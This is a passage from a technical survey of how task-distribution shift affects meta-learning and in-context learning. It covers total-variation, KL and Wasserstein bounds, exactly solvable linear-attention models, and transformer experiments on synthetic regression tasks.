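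In the two-task example, where the losses were 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B, 0.4 of the probability moves from A to B. Multiplying this by the difference in loss, also 0.4, gives a bound of 0.16, which is the exact gap. Knowing only that losses lie between 0 and 1 would give a bound of 0.4. The bound holds for any θ and needs no separate term for tasks outside P. When a fifth of the test tasks were of a new type C, the distance was 0.5 and the gap was 0.28 or 0.12, depending on the loss on C.

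The bound ignores how similar the tasks are. If every training coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and every test coin with probability 0.51, the distance between the task distributions is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

Fallah and colleagues measure the total variation distance between the distributions of examples that tasks produce, which is only 0.01 for the two coins. They show that MAML's generalisation error on an unseen task depends on the distance between that task's data distribution and those of the training tasks. Their assumptions limit how much adaptation can increase this error, even though a support set of K examples has K chances to differ from a familiar one. The adaptation step averages K gradients, each with norm at most G, so replacing one example moves the adapted weights by at most 2αG/K, where α is the step size.

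Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover the models people usually train with MAML. Total variation distance can also exaggerate small differences between tasks. Two different noiseless sine waves cross at only a few points, so the distance between the distributions of their examples is 1 even if their amplitudes are 2.70 and 2.71.

### KL divergence

For a system trained only on tasks from P, Jose and colleagues put the change of distribution inside the first term of the sampling bound:

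(1/N) Σᵢ √( (D + I(θ; Zᵢ)) / 2 )

The term for finite data per task is the same as before, except that it averages over tasks from Q. D is the KL divergence, in nats, between the distributions of data sets that random tasks produce under P and under Q. As the number of tasks and examples grows, the information terms should shrink toward zero for a well-designed learner, but √(D/2) remains.

The square root comes from a technique called a change of measure. For any function f, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

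E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f]

Let f be λ times the difference between a loss and its average under Q. For losses between 0 and 1, the last term is at most λ²/8, so λ(R_P − R_Q) ≤ D + λ²/8. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(8D) to minimise the right side gives R_P − R_Q ≤ √(D/2). A negative λ gives the same bound for R_Q − R_P.

The ceiling reaches 1 when D reaches 2 nats, which doesn't take an extreme shift. If each task is a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, moving the mean by two standard deviations gives a D of exactly 2 between the task distributions. Their total variation distance is 0.68, so the simpler bound is still informative. By Pinsker's inequality, TV never exceeds √(D/2), so for losses in a known range, the KL ceiling on the shift gap is never lower than the total variation ceiling when both compare the same distributions. KL divergence is still useful because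 it adds up across independent observations, combines with mutual information in one formula, and works for unbounded losses if large values are rare enough.

Jose and colleagues also allow some training tasks to come from Q. If the training loss weights tasks from P by w and those from Q by 1 − w, the term containing D is multiplied by w. Setting w to zero removes this term, but θ then depends heavily on the few tasks from Q. With 1,000 candidates for θ and ten tasks from Q, the sampling term alone could be as high as √(6.9/20) = 0.59.

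The shift counts twice in a bound on the excess loss. The trained θ does at least as well on the training tasks as the θ that is best for Q, but moving to Q may raise the trained θ's loss by as much as √(D/2) and lower the best θ's loss by the same amount. With unlimited data the bound becomes 2√(D/2), which is vacuous once D reaches half a nat.

Liu's bound looks much tighter. For losses between 0 and 1, its shift term is √(D/2n), where D is again the divergence between whole data sets and n is the number of examples in each. Liu then replaces D/n with the divergence between single examples from a training task and a test task. This step is correct if all training data come from one fixed task and all test data from another, because the examples are then independent and D is exactly n times the single-example divergence.

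Dividing D by n fails when the tasks themselves are random. Examples from the same task are related through that task, so D does not keep growing with n. For the normal distributions two standard deviations apart, with measurement noise of variance 1, D is 2n/(n + 1), which is 1 for one measurement, 1.98 for a hundred, and never above 2. Dividing by n would therefore shrink the shift term towards zero as data sets grow, even though the gap may not shrink.

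Liu's formula fails in a small example. Some coins always land heads and the others are fair, and the system predicts heads every time, whatever flips it has seen. Its error rate is 0 on the first kind and 1/2 on the second. If 90% of training coins and 10% of test coins are fair, the average error is 0.45 in training and 0.05 at test, a difference of 0.40 for any number of flips. D is at most 1.76 nats, so with 100 flips per coin the formula allows a difference of at most 0.094. The proof treats the average over all examples from all tasks as an average of independent values, but the values here are not independent. It also evaluates the test tasks with parameters chosen independently of those tasks' data, so it doesn't account for adaptation to a test task. For random tasks, the shift term must keep the form used by Jose and colleagues, which does not divide by n.

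### Training on more tasks than the test contains

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and both analyses put the training distribution first, as D(P‖Q). A task with probability p in training and q at test then contributes p ln(p/q), which is infinite if the task occurs in training but never at test. D(P‖Q) is therefore infinite when a system is trained on many kinds of task and used on only a few of them.

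Suppose half the training coins land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, and all test coins are of the second kind. D between the task distributions is infinite. D between the data sets is finite, because a coin with probability 0.8 can produce any sequence of flips, but it grows from 1.9 nats at six flips to 2.3 at seven, where the upper bound on the shift gap becomes vacuous. The shift gap of an ideally trained predictor is zero, because the training distribution is symmetric between heads and tails and the predictor does equally well on both kinds of coin. More flips improve its predictions but also raise the upper bound.

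Liu gives broad-to-narrow training its own theorem for this reason, noting that the divergence leaves a "persistent bias" at any sample size in supervised learning and may be unbounded in reinforcement learning. The theorem starts from N pairs of data sets. For each pair, a coin toss Uᵢ decides which one goes into training and which stays out. For a target task t, let fᵢ be the difference between the two losses in pair i, counting a loss only if its data set comes from t. With n_t training data sets from t, the ceiling is the average over target tasks of

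(1/n_t) Σᵢ √( I(fᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) / 2n )

where Z stands for all the data. The information is large if the system does noticeably better on whichever data set it trained on.

This quantity compares two draws of data from the same target tasks, so it differs from R_Q − R_P. When the two-task system is used only on B, its shift gap is 0.5 − 0.14 = 0.36. If its θ is fixed, the coin tosses don't affect the losses, and Liu's upper bound is zero. The theorem limits overfitting to the target tasks' training data, but not how much harder those tasks may be than the rest.

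Liu concludes that adding weakly related tasks has limited benefit and may worsen the bound, because the sum covers all N pairs while n_t stays the same. But if neither data set in a pair comes from the target task, fᵢ is zero whichever way the coin lands, so the pair adds nothing to the sum. Extra tasks can therefore raise the bound only by changing θ, and experiments are needed to determine whether they help or hurt.

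For a fixed θ, a simpler way to avoid the infinite divergence is to repeat the change of measure with P and Q exchanged, which gives a ceiling of √(D(Q‖P)/2). If Q is P restricted to a subset of tasks, with their relative frequencies unchanged, D(Q‖P) is the logarithm of one over the share kept, and the total variation distance is one minus that share. Keeping half the tasks gives a ceiling of 0.59 from the divergence and 0.5 from the total variation distance. Keeping a tenth gives 1.07 and 0.9. Even 0.9 is a weak ceiling, because the remaining tenth might be the hardest tasks.

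### Agents that choose their own data

An agent that starts from a wrong prior makes poor choices, which affect what it learns next. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) calculated how far such errors can spread. Their main example is Thompson sampling, a method for slot-machine problems. At each step the agent draws one possible machine from its current beliefs and pulls the arm that would be best on that machine.

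Let the real machines come from Q and let the agent use P as its prior. Over H pulls, its expected total reward differs from that of the same method with the correct prior by at most

2H² × TV(P, Q) × B

where B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two arms of a machine. Both agents play the same test tasks, so this bounds a form of excess loss and not the shift gap.

The proof has three steps. After the two priors are updated on the same observations, the resulting beliefs differ by at most 2·TV on average, so the agents choose differently at each pull with probability at most 2·TV. Over H pulls, the probability that their histories diverge is at most 2H·TV. After they diverge, the agent with the wrong prior can lose at most B per pull, or BH in total.

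Suppose the TV distance is 0.01 and B is 1. Over ten pulls, the bound is 2 × 10² × 0.01 = 2, while the largest possible loss is 10. Over 100 pulls, the bound is 200, but the agent can't lose more than 100. At this distance, the bound is informative only for fewer than 50 pulls.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about H² × TV/2, within a factor of four of the upper bound, so a general bound can't grow more slowly than H² over short horizons. In these examples the machine has far more arms than the agent has pulls, so the agent can't gather the long run of data that would usually correct a wrong prior. The result also depends on the decision rule. Under Thompson sampling, the agent's choices change gradually with the prior, while a rule that always pulls a certain arm if the prior gives it any chance of being best could change completely after a tiny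 change in the prior.

The bound gives an estimate of how many training tasks an agent needs. For machines that either pay or don't, and whose payout rates follow a standard family of priors, the number of tasks needed to learn the prior to within a distance ε grows as 1/ε². Doubling H while holding the guaranteed loss fixed requires an ε one quarter as large, and therefore 16 times as many tasks. In a simulation with six arms and ten pulls, an agent that learned only the average payouts performed well below one with the correct prior. An agent that also learned how the payouts were correlated performed nearly as well as the one with the correct prior after 5,000 exploratory episodes.

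Simchowitz and colleagues use a single distance for everything that may differ between environments. Liu's analysis of reinforcement learning splits the divergence into parts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count less, the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ). Liu's shift term is √(2D)/(1 − γ), and for an episode of H + 1 steps

D ≤ D(initial states) + (H + 1) × max[ D(transitions) + D(rewards) ]

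The maximum is taken over all state-action pairs. The formula follows from writing the probability of an episode as the product of the probability of the first state and, at each step, the probabilities of the action, the next state and the reward. With the same policy in both environments, the action probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum.

If a robot's moves succeed 90% of the time in training and 85% at test, and nothing else changes, this adds 0.011 nats per step. After ten steps the ceiling is 47% of 1/(1 − γ), and after 46 steps it is vacuous. Liu presents the split as a way to see which kind of change causes the gap. It does separate slippery floors from new starting positions, but it counts a change in full even if the agent never visits the affected state. If rewards are fixed numbers, changing one from 0.5 to 0.6 makes D infinite,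 since neither environment could produce the other's reward. The formula also compares two individual environments, so extending it to two distributions of environments requires a further argument.

### Wasserstein distance

Unlike total variation and KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance between task distributions can reflect that a coin with probability 0.51 is almost the same task as one with probability 0.50, because it depends on how far probability moves as well as how much of it moves. Liu and colleagues apply it at two levels. The distance between two tasks is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one task's data into the other's. The distance between P and Q, called the lifted Wasserstein distance and written 𝕎(P, Q) here, is the smallest average distance that tasks must move to turn P into Q, using the first distance to measure how far each task moves.

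Their theorem, published in July 2026, is linear in this distance:

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ C × 𝕎(P, Q), with C = L(K + √2 max{1, K})

The data must lie in a bounded region, and the loss and the predictor f must be Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. This multiple is L for the loss and K for the predictor, which takes as inputs the new example and the whole set of examples in its context.

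The constant C comes from pairing each task from P with a task from Q so that the average distance between paired tasks is as small as possible, then matching the examples within each pair. Switching from one task to the other changes the context by the distance between them, which changes the prediction by at most K times that distance and the loss by at most LK times that distance. The new example also changes, which adds to the loss change at most √2 L max{1, K} times the distance the example moves. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound C × 𝕎(P, Q).

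If training uses sine waves with amplitudes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the test uses 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1, no test task occurs in training, so the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The lifted Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1, because changing each training wave into the nearest test wave moves no point by more than 0.1.

The difficulty is finding a small enough K. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed weights is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, but their proof multiplies together one factor per layer, each above 1. If every factor were 3, K would be around 530,000 for a 12-layer transformer, and a distance of 0.1 would give an upper bound too large to be useful. The true value of K may be far smaller. Their experiments compare two kinds of transformer, and one experiment includes label noise only at test, but none compares a change in loss with the upper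 bound.

The theorem also assumes that the predictor sees the task's entire distribution, as if the support set were infinite. For a support set of k examples, Liu and colleagues add 2C × 𝕎(P, Q) to the four terms of their earlier bound to get an upper bound on the excess loss under Q. The factor of two appears for the same reason as in the KL bound. For a given predictor, the shift term doesn't shrink with more training tasks or more examples.

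### What the ceilings can establish

With the coins, we can compare the three distances directly with the actual gap. In each row of the table, the system makes the best possible predictions for its training coins, and its loss is the squared error on the next flip.

| Training coins | Test coins | TV | √(D(P‖Q)/2), tasks | 𝕎(P, Q) | Actual shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.2, half 0.8 | All 0.8 | 0.5 | infinite | 0.3 | 0 |
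| All 0.8 | Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| All 0.50 | All 0.51 | 1 | infinite | 0.01 | 0 |

The TV and KL columns give upper bounds on the gap directly, while 𝕎 must be multiplied by C to give one. In the second row, the predictor ignores its context and always gives heads a probability of 0.8, so K is 0, C is 2.83 and the resulting bound is 0.85.

The first two rows swap P and Q. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are the same in both directions, although one shift is harmless and the other more than doubles the loss, from 0.16 to 0.34. KL divergence differs between the directions, but it is infinite for the harmless one. A high upper bound therefore does not predict failure. A bound on the absolute gap also does not show whether the loss will rise or fall, whereas the covariance formula does.

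The distances also depend mainly on P and Q, so they do little to help choose between training methods. Total variation gives the same upper bound for two systems with the same range of losses, even if one does badly on the tasks that become common.

These distances are also hard to measure, because a designer usually has only sampled tasks and no formula for either distribution. If tasks vary continuously, two samples will almost never share a task, so comparing them directly would give a total variation of 1 even when P and Q are identical. The Wasserstein distance can be estimated from samples, but the error falls as slowly as N^(−1/s). A designer who has tasks from Q with labelled data can instead estimate R_Q directly. With 100 independent test tasks and losses between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average loss is at most 0.05 in any number of dimensions.

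The upper bounds are more useful before any test tasks exist, if other evidence limits how far the distribution can shift. Suppose the makers of a health application have good reason to believe that moving to a new population would replace at most 5% of the user profiles, and that the application will respond to each profile as before. The total variation distance is then at most 0.05, so the average loss can rise by at most 0.05, even if the application fails completely for every new profile.

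## Models in which the gap can be calculated exactly

Theorists can calculate the gap exactly, instead of only bounding it from above, if they fix one very simple system and one family of tasks and calculate the loss under both P and Q. Most of this work uses the linear-regression tasks of Garg and colleagues and a transformer reduced to a single matrix.

### A transformer reduced to one matrix

Each task is again a list of d weights, w, and each output is y = w·x plus noise of variance v. The system reads n pairs (x, y) and then predicts the output for a new x. The tasks have mean zero, and the covariance matrix of w is C_train for tasks from P and C_test for tasks from Q. The principal directions of each matrix are perpendicular directions along which w varies independently, each with its own variance.

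Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. The standard version, softmax attention, passes the similarities between positions through a nonlinear function that turns them into positive weights adding up to 1. Linear attention leaves that function out. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, show that on these tasks a single layer of linear attention comes down to two steps. The first makes a rough estimate of w by multiplying each input by its output and averaging:

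ŵ = (d/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The second multiplies this estimate by a d × d matrix Γ and takes the dot product with the new input x, giving the prediction x·(Γŵ). The matrix Γ makes up all of θ except for an extra column, which contributes almost nothing when d is large.

The inputs have variance 1/d in each direction, and the factor d makes up for this, so ŵ is right on average. If the tasks have an average variance of 1 per direction, ŵ misses w in every direction by an error of variance

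s = (1 + v) d/n

Even with noiseless outputs, s is above zero, because each product yx also includes the part of y that comes from the other weights.

The prediction is linear in Γ, so meta-training is a least-squares problem, and this is why the model can be solved. With unlimited training data, the best Γ takes the component of ŵ along each principal direction of C_train and multiplies it by

a = λ/(λ + s)

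where λ is the variance of the training tasks in that direction. This is the rule from the system with one learned number, applied once per direction. (With λ = 1 and s = 1/n, a is n/(n + 1).) Where the training tasks hardly vary, a is close to zero, and the model discards most of what the support set reveals about that direction.

### How many training tasks the model needs

A real training set contains a finite number N of tasks. Lu and colleagues study the case where P has the same variance in every direction. They draw N tasks from P, build m training prompts from them, and let d grow while n/d, N/d and m/d² stay constant. These proportions come from counting unknowns. Estimating d weights takes on the order of d examples, learning the task covariance takes on the order of d tasks, and fitting the d² entries of Γ takes on the order of d² prompts.

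They then compare the loss on new tasks from P with the loss on fresh prompts from the N training tasks. The difference is the part of the sampling gap that comes from having only N tasks. With noiseless outputs, and with both n/d and m/d² very large, it equals 1 − N/d when N is below d, and zero when N is above d.

The transition occurs because, when N < d, the training tasks span only N of the d dimensions, and the learned Γ keeps those and discards the others. On average, a new task has a share 1 − N/d of its variance in the discarded dimensions. In 100 dimensions, training on 50 tasks therefore discards half of a new task's variance, and training on 100 discards none. With shorter prompts, the difference doesn't reach zero at N = d, but it falls roughly in proportion to 1/N beyond that point.

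An ideal Bayesian predictor that took the N training tasks as its prior would do far worse on new tasks than linear attention. Lu and colleagues show that the number of training tasks this predictor needs grows exponentially with d. Linear attention needs only a small multiple of d because it can't represent such a prior, and so can't memorise the tasks. Γ stores only their covariance, which can be estimated fairly well from several times d tasks. Full transformers aren't limited in this way, though Raventós and colleagues found a similar transition in them by experiment.

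The loss also depends on the number of prompts, m. Without regularisation (a penalty on large entries in Γ), it rises sharply when m is close to d², where there are just enough prompts to fit every entry exactly. This happens on both old and new tasks, so a high test loss at that point isn't necessarily caused by a change of tasks.

### Alignment between training and test tasks

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, solve the same model for any C_train and C_test. Their formula splits the test loss in two:

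R_Q = scalar term + (1/d) tr(C_test K)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The scalar term depends on the test tasks only through their average variance. The second term, the misalignment term, is linear in C_test and depends on the directions in which the test tasks vary. The matrix K is computed from C_train, the noise and the three ratios n/d, N/d and m/d², so it doesn't involve Q.

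With unlimited training tasks and prompts, K has the value (1 − a)² in each principal direction of C_train. That is the squared share of the signal that Γ removes. The formula then becomes

R_Q = v + s × avg(a²) + avg( t(1 − a)² )

where t is the variance of the test tasks along each of those directions and avg is the average over directions. The middle term is the error in ŵ that Γ lets through. If P and Q have the same average variance, everything except the last term cancels in the shift gap:

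R_Q − R_P = avg( (t − λ)(1 − a)² )

So the loss rises when variance moves into directions along which the training tasks varied little.

With finite numbers of tasks and prompts, and m above d², the matrix is

K = qF − s²F′, with F = (A·C_train + s·I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, F′ is the derivative of F with respect to s, and q is the loss on the training tasks divided by m/d². The number A lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as N grows. It is included because N sampled tasks represent C_train only imperfectly. When m is below d², K contains a further correction.

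Letey and colleagues compare this with a much simpler measure of misalignment, tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d. When the two matrices share their principal directions, this is the average ratio of test variance to training variance across those directions. For example, if the training variances in two directions are 1.6 and 0.4 and the test variances are 0.4 and 1.6, the measure is (0.4/1.6 + 1.6/0.4)/2 = 2.125, compared with 1 for test tasks from P.

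To get the losses as well, let the outputs be noiseless and n/d be 2.5, so that s = 0.4. Then a is 0.8 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, and (1 − a)² is 0.04 and 0.25. (The theory needs a large d, but the numbers are the same if each direction stands for half of a large number of directions.)

| Test variances | Simple measure | R_Q | Shift gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 (same as P) | 1 | 0.260 | 0 | 0 |
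| 2 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.218 | −0.042 | 0.051 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.563 | 0.323 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 0.4 and 1.6 | 2.125 | 0.386 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 0 and 2 | 2.5 | 0.428 | 0.168 | 0.261 |

In the fourth row, a system trained on the test tasks would also reach 0.260, so the test tasks are exactly as difficult as the training tasks and the whole gap is misfit. The negative gap in the second row is an example of a more general result. Letey and colleagues prove that, for a given C_train and average test variance, the loss is lowest when all test tasks lie along the strongest training direction. Their proof covers m above d², and they have only numerical evidence below that.

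Training with equal variance in every direction would remove the shift gap, because K would then be the same in every direction. A system trained this way would have a loss of 0.286 in every row of the table. Its loss would be 0.026 higher than that of the system in the table on tasks from P, and 0.100 lower when the variances are swapped.

Longer prompts at test time shrink only the scalar term. In the fourth row, the loss would fall from 0.386 towards 0.208, but the loss under P would fall by the same amount, so the gap would stay at 0.126, as it did for the system with one learned number.

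The simple measure is misleading when some training variances are tiny. Training variances of 0.01 and 0.0001 have inverses of 100 and 10,000, so the measure treats test tasks along the second direction as a hundred times worse. But with s = 0.4, (1 − a)² is 0.95 for the first direction and 0.9995 for the second. The model discards nearly all the signal in both cases, and with unlimited training data the most it can lose is the whole signal.

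### When more or better-matched training tasks hurt

Letey and colleagues checked their formula against simulations with d = 120, prompts of 240 examples, 57,600 training prompts and a noise variance of 0.01. The training variances fell evenly from nearly 2 in the strongest direction to nearly 0 in the weakest. The test tasks came either from P or from a single direction. The simulated losses matched the theory. For test tasks from P, adding training tasks steadily lowered the loss. For some poorly aligned directions, the loss varied non-monotonically or even rose throughout as training tasks were added.

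The formula explains this. As N grows, Γ lets more directions through, and each one brings in some of the error in ŵ. That extra error raises the loss on every test task, but only tasks that vary along the new directions benefit from including them. With very few training tasks, the model answers close to zero and its loss is about 1.01 on any of these tests. The formula for unlimited tasks and prompts gives a loss of 0.31 on tasks from P, 0.25 on the strongest direction and 1.15 on the weakest, where always answering zero would be better.

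Training on tasks from Q doesn't always give the lowest loss on Q. Letey and colleagues show this in an example with d = 100, where the test variance of the direction ranked i is proportional to i^(−0.9). When N was small, training on a distribution whose variance fell off more steeply gave a lower loss on Q than training on Q itself. A small set of tasks can't cover every direction, but concentrating it on the high-variance directions at least teaches the model those. Making the distribution too steep raised the loss again, and the advantage shrank as N increased.

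The advantage of a deliberate mismatch must disappear with unlimited tasks and prompts, because training on Q then minimises R_Q directly. When tasks are few, the mismatch creates some misfit but reduces the sampling gap by making better use of them.

Letey and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment term predicts the loss of an ordinary, nonlinear transformer. They trained a two-layer softmax model with d = 20 on one training distribution and tested it on many others. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of the losses with the order each measure gave, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

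| Measure | Rank correlation with the transformer's test loss |
|---|---|
| Full misalignment term | 0.99 |
| tr(C_test F) | 0.98 |
| tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) | 0.96 |
| Inverse of centred kernel alignment, a general similarity score | 0.39 |

The simple measure did almost as well as the full one, so the corrections for finite data added little here. The test was also fairly undemanding, because all the test distributions had the same principal directions as the training distribution, and a rank correlation depends only on the order of the losses, not their size.

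### Tasks between the training subspaces

So far every direction has had at least some training variance. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, look at training tasks that fill only an r-dimensional subspace of the d dimensions, as a plane does in ordinary space. The test tasks fill another r-dimensional subspace, at an angle θ to the first (θ here is an angle, not the meta-parameters). For very long prompts, the loss of the optimal linear-attention model is

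r sin²(θ) + v

In this limit Γ becomes a projection onto the training subspace and removes the part of each test task that lies outside it. With r = 5 and noiseless outputs, the loss is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the model does no better than always predicting zero. Since the model's loss on tasks from P is zero, all of this loss is shift gap.

The result assumes that the training tasks have exactly zero variance outside their subspace. In principle, a tiny variance would be enough to overturn it, but only with enormous training prompts. Kwon and colleagues used a variance of 0.00001 and 200 examples per prompt in their experiments, which makes *a* about 0.0004 outside the subspace. At that variance, raising *a* to one half would take training prompts of around 500,000 examples.

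The outcome changes if half the training tasks come from one subspace and half from another at right angles to it. The model then handles every subspace in between, even though no training task could have come from there. With noiseless outputs, training prompts longer than

(2r + 1)(r/δ − 1)

examples, and test prompts at least as long, bring the loss below δ at every angle. For r = 5 and δ = 0.5 that is 99 examples. Kwon and colleagues extend the theorem to more subspaces by replacing the 2 with their number, so four subspaces need 189.

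The total variation distance is 1 here, yet the gap is close to zero. An ideal Bayesian predictor would fail, because tasks between the two subspaces have zero probability under P. Linear attention succeeds because Γ depends only on the covariance. An equal mixture of the two subspaces has the same covariance as a single normal distribution over their combined span, so training produces the same Γ in both cases. However, the model can't use the fact that each training task lies in one subspace or the other.

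This explanation doesn't apply to larger transformers, which can represent more than a covariance. But when Kwon and colleagues trained a small six-layer GPT-2 model on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, its loss also fell to nearly zero at all angles, given long enough prompts. The same kind of model trained on one subspace showed the predicted sin² loss. They found the same pattern with curves. A transformer trained only on multiples of cos(πx) did worse as the test curves included more of cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). A transformer trained on multiples of each of the three curves separately could also fit mixtures of them.

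Kwon and colleagues suspect that in many reports of transformers generalising out of distribution, the test tasks are new but still combinations of training tasks. Their theorem fits experiments by Goddard and colleagues, who attribute such generalisation to the diversity of the training tasks.

### Heavy-tailed training distributions

Two task distributions can have the same covariance and still differ in how often they produce extreme tasks. Linear attention with unlimited training data would learn the same Γ from both, but a full transformer can learn a different predictor from each. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) gives upper bounds and experimental results on how the frequency of extreme tasks affects in-context learning, but no exact formula.

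They compare the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, with Student-t distributions, whose tails are heavier. The parameter ν sets how heavy: the lower it is, the more often extreme tasks occur, and an infinite ν gives the normal distribution. One bound concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that has seen n observations from a task w. On average, the tasks it still considers plausible differ from w by an amount whose leading term is proportional to

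log(1/π(w)) / n

where π(w) is the probability density of the task under P. The table gives log(1/π) for a task with a single weight, when both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Distance of w from 0, in standard deviations | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The normal distribution has a slight advantage for tasks near the centre. For a task ten standard deviations away, the predictor trained on the normal distribution would need about five times as many examples to reduce the term to the same size.

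The other bound, on the sampling gap, is larger when the tails are heavy. It shrinks as 1/√N for every distribution, but to hold with probability 1 − δ it must include a factor of δ^(−1/q), where q depends on how heavy the tails are. For δ = 0.01, this factor is 10 when ν is 3 and 1.7 when ν is 10. The comparison is rough because other factors also depend on q. Extreme tasks have a large effect on the average loss, and a small training set may contain hardly any of them.

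Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with ν equal to 3, 5, 10 or infinity, with the variance held fixed and 64 examples in each prompt. They drew the test tasks from a normal distribution and moved its mean progressively further from zero. When every training prompt used a new task, training on the lighter-tailed distributions worked best for small shifts, and training on the heavier-tailed ones worked best for large shifts. With few training tasks, the heavy tails lost their advantage even for large shifts. The first pattern also appeared when the transformers had to predict the next value of a random process that keeps returning to its mean.

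Azizian and Hasan predicted that strong dependence between successive observations would also increase the number of tasks needed, and tested this on random processes with long memory. Cutting the training set from 5,000 tasks to 500 tripled the error for the process with the longest memory, even without any shift, but barely changed it for one with a shorter memory. Results like these matter most to designers who can choose P freely, as with TabPFN's artificial tables. For them, heavier tails are worthwhile only if there are enough training tasks.

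### What the solvable models leave out

The most obvious omission is nonlinear tasks. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the exact theory to outputs of the form f(w·x), where f is a fixed function. They find that linear attention learns only the best linear approximation to f, and the rest acts as noise. If f is a sine and w·x has variance 1, this noise has a variance of 0.064, or 15% of the variance of the outputs. More tasks or prompts cannot bring the loss below 0.064. If f is symmetric about zero, such as f(z) = z², it has no linear part, so the model learns nothing useful from its prompt. The alignment formula still holds once the signal and noise are adjusted, but the model it describes fails to learn most of what makes the task nonlinear.

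*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses linear attention with L layers. In the simplest case, the model's loss matches that of L steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. More layers help most when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

The alignment formula also assumes that the inputs are the same in training and test. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies one layer of softmax attention when the inputs change instead of the weights. The loss again depends on the angle between the training and test input subspaces, but not on that angle alone. Even when both sets of inputs span the same space, the model can do no better than random guessing on certain test inputs. A covariance-based measure of alignment would not detect this failure.

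The formulas for linear attention with finitely many tasks and prompts are exact only as d goes to infinity, and parts of their derivation are heuristic. Simulations with around 100 dimensions agree closely with the formulas, which supports the calculations. However, the simulated tasks follow the same assumptions as the theory, with normally distributed inputs and weights whose covariance the experimenter knows.

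## Transformers trained on synthetic tasks, and tests of language models

A full transformer can learn many rules from the same training tasks, and no theory yet predicts which one it will learn. When researchers generate the tasks, they know P exactly, can choose any Q, and can often calculate what an ideal predictor would predict from the same examples.

### From recalling training tasks to solving new ones

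Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks, N, in an influential experiment reported in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear functions of eight inputs, with noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. They drew N lists of weights, each defining one task, from a normal distribution and built every training prompt from one of these tasks. They then tested the transformers on fresh draws from the same distribution, which is P, so the experiment measures a sampling gap.

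Raventós and colleagues compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. The first, the "recall" predictor, is the Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. It is the best possible method for tasks from the full normal distribution. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recall predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression, and eventually it solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

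To find the threshold, they trained the transformer on more prompts from the same N tasks, which should favour recall of those tasks. The extra prompts moved its predictions away from those of ridge regression below about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, and closer to them above 2¹⁵ tasks. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold.

Above the threshold, then, the transformer does well on new tasks because it fails to minimise its training loss; the recall predictor would achieve a lower one. Limited memory doesn't fully explain this failure. Raventós and colleagues blurred the recall predictor by replacing each remembered task with a narrow range of similar ones. Even with the best amount of blur, this predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

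The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs to 2¹⁶ for 32. A smaller transformer switched at fewer tasks, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Below the threshold, the small transformers came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved back towards recall.

Whether the general rule lasts above the threshold is less certain. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (October 2026) analyses a topic model, a simple statistical model of text. Above a threshold of task diversity, the general solution appears first and lasts for a while before a specialised one replaces it. The excess loss of specialised learning is roughly half the number of parameters in the process that generates the data, divided by the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Doubling those parameters therefore doubles the text needed to specialise. Raventós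 and colleagues saw no return to recall above the threshold when they trained small transformers four times as long, but if the general solution lasts longer as task diversity increases, their runs may have ended before a specialised one could replace it.

### Training on part of a sphere

Training on more tasks from P doesn't directly help with tasks that P can't produce. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks by restricting P. Each task is a linear function of ten inputs with a weight vector of length 1, so the vector is a point on the unit sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training vectors come from a cap of this sphere, which contains every point within an angle φ of a fixed pole. When φ is 180 degrees, the cap is the whole sphere.

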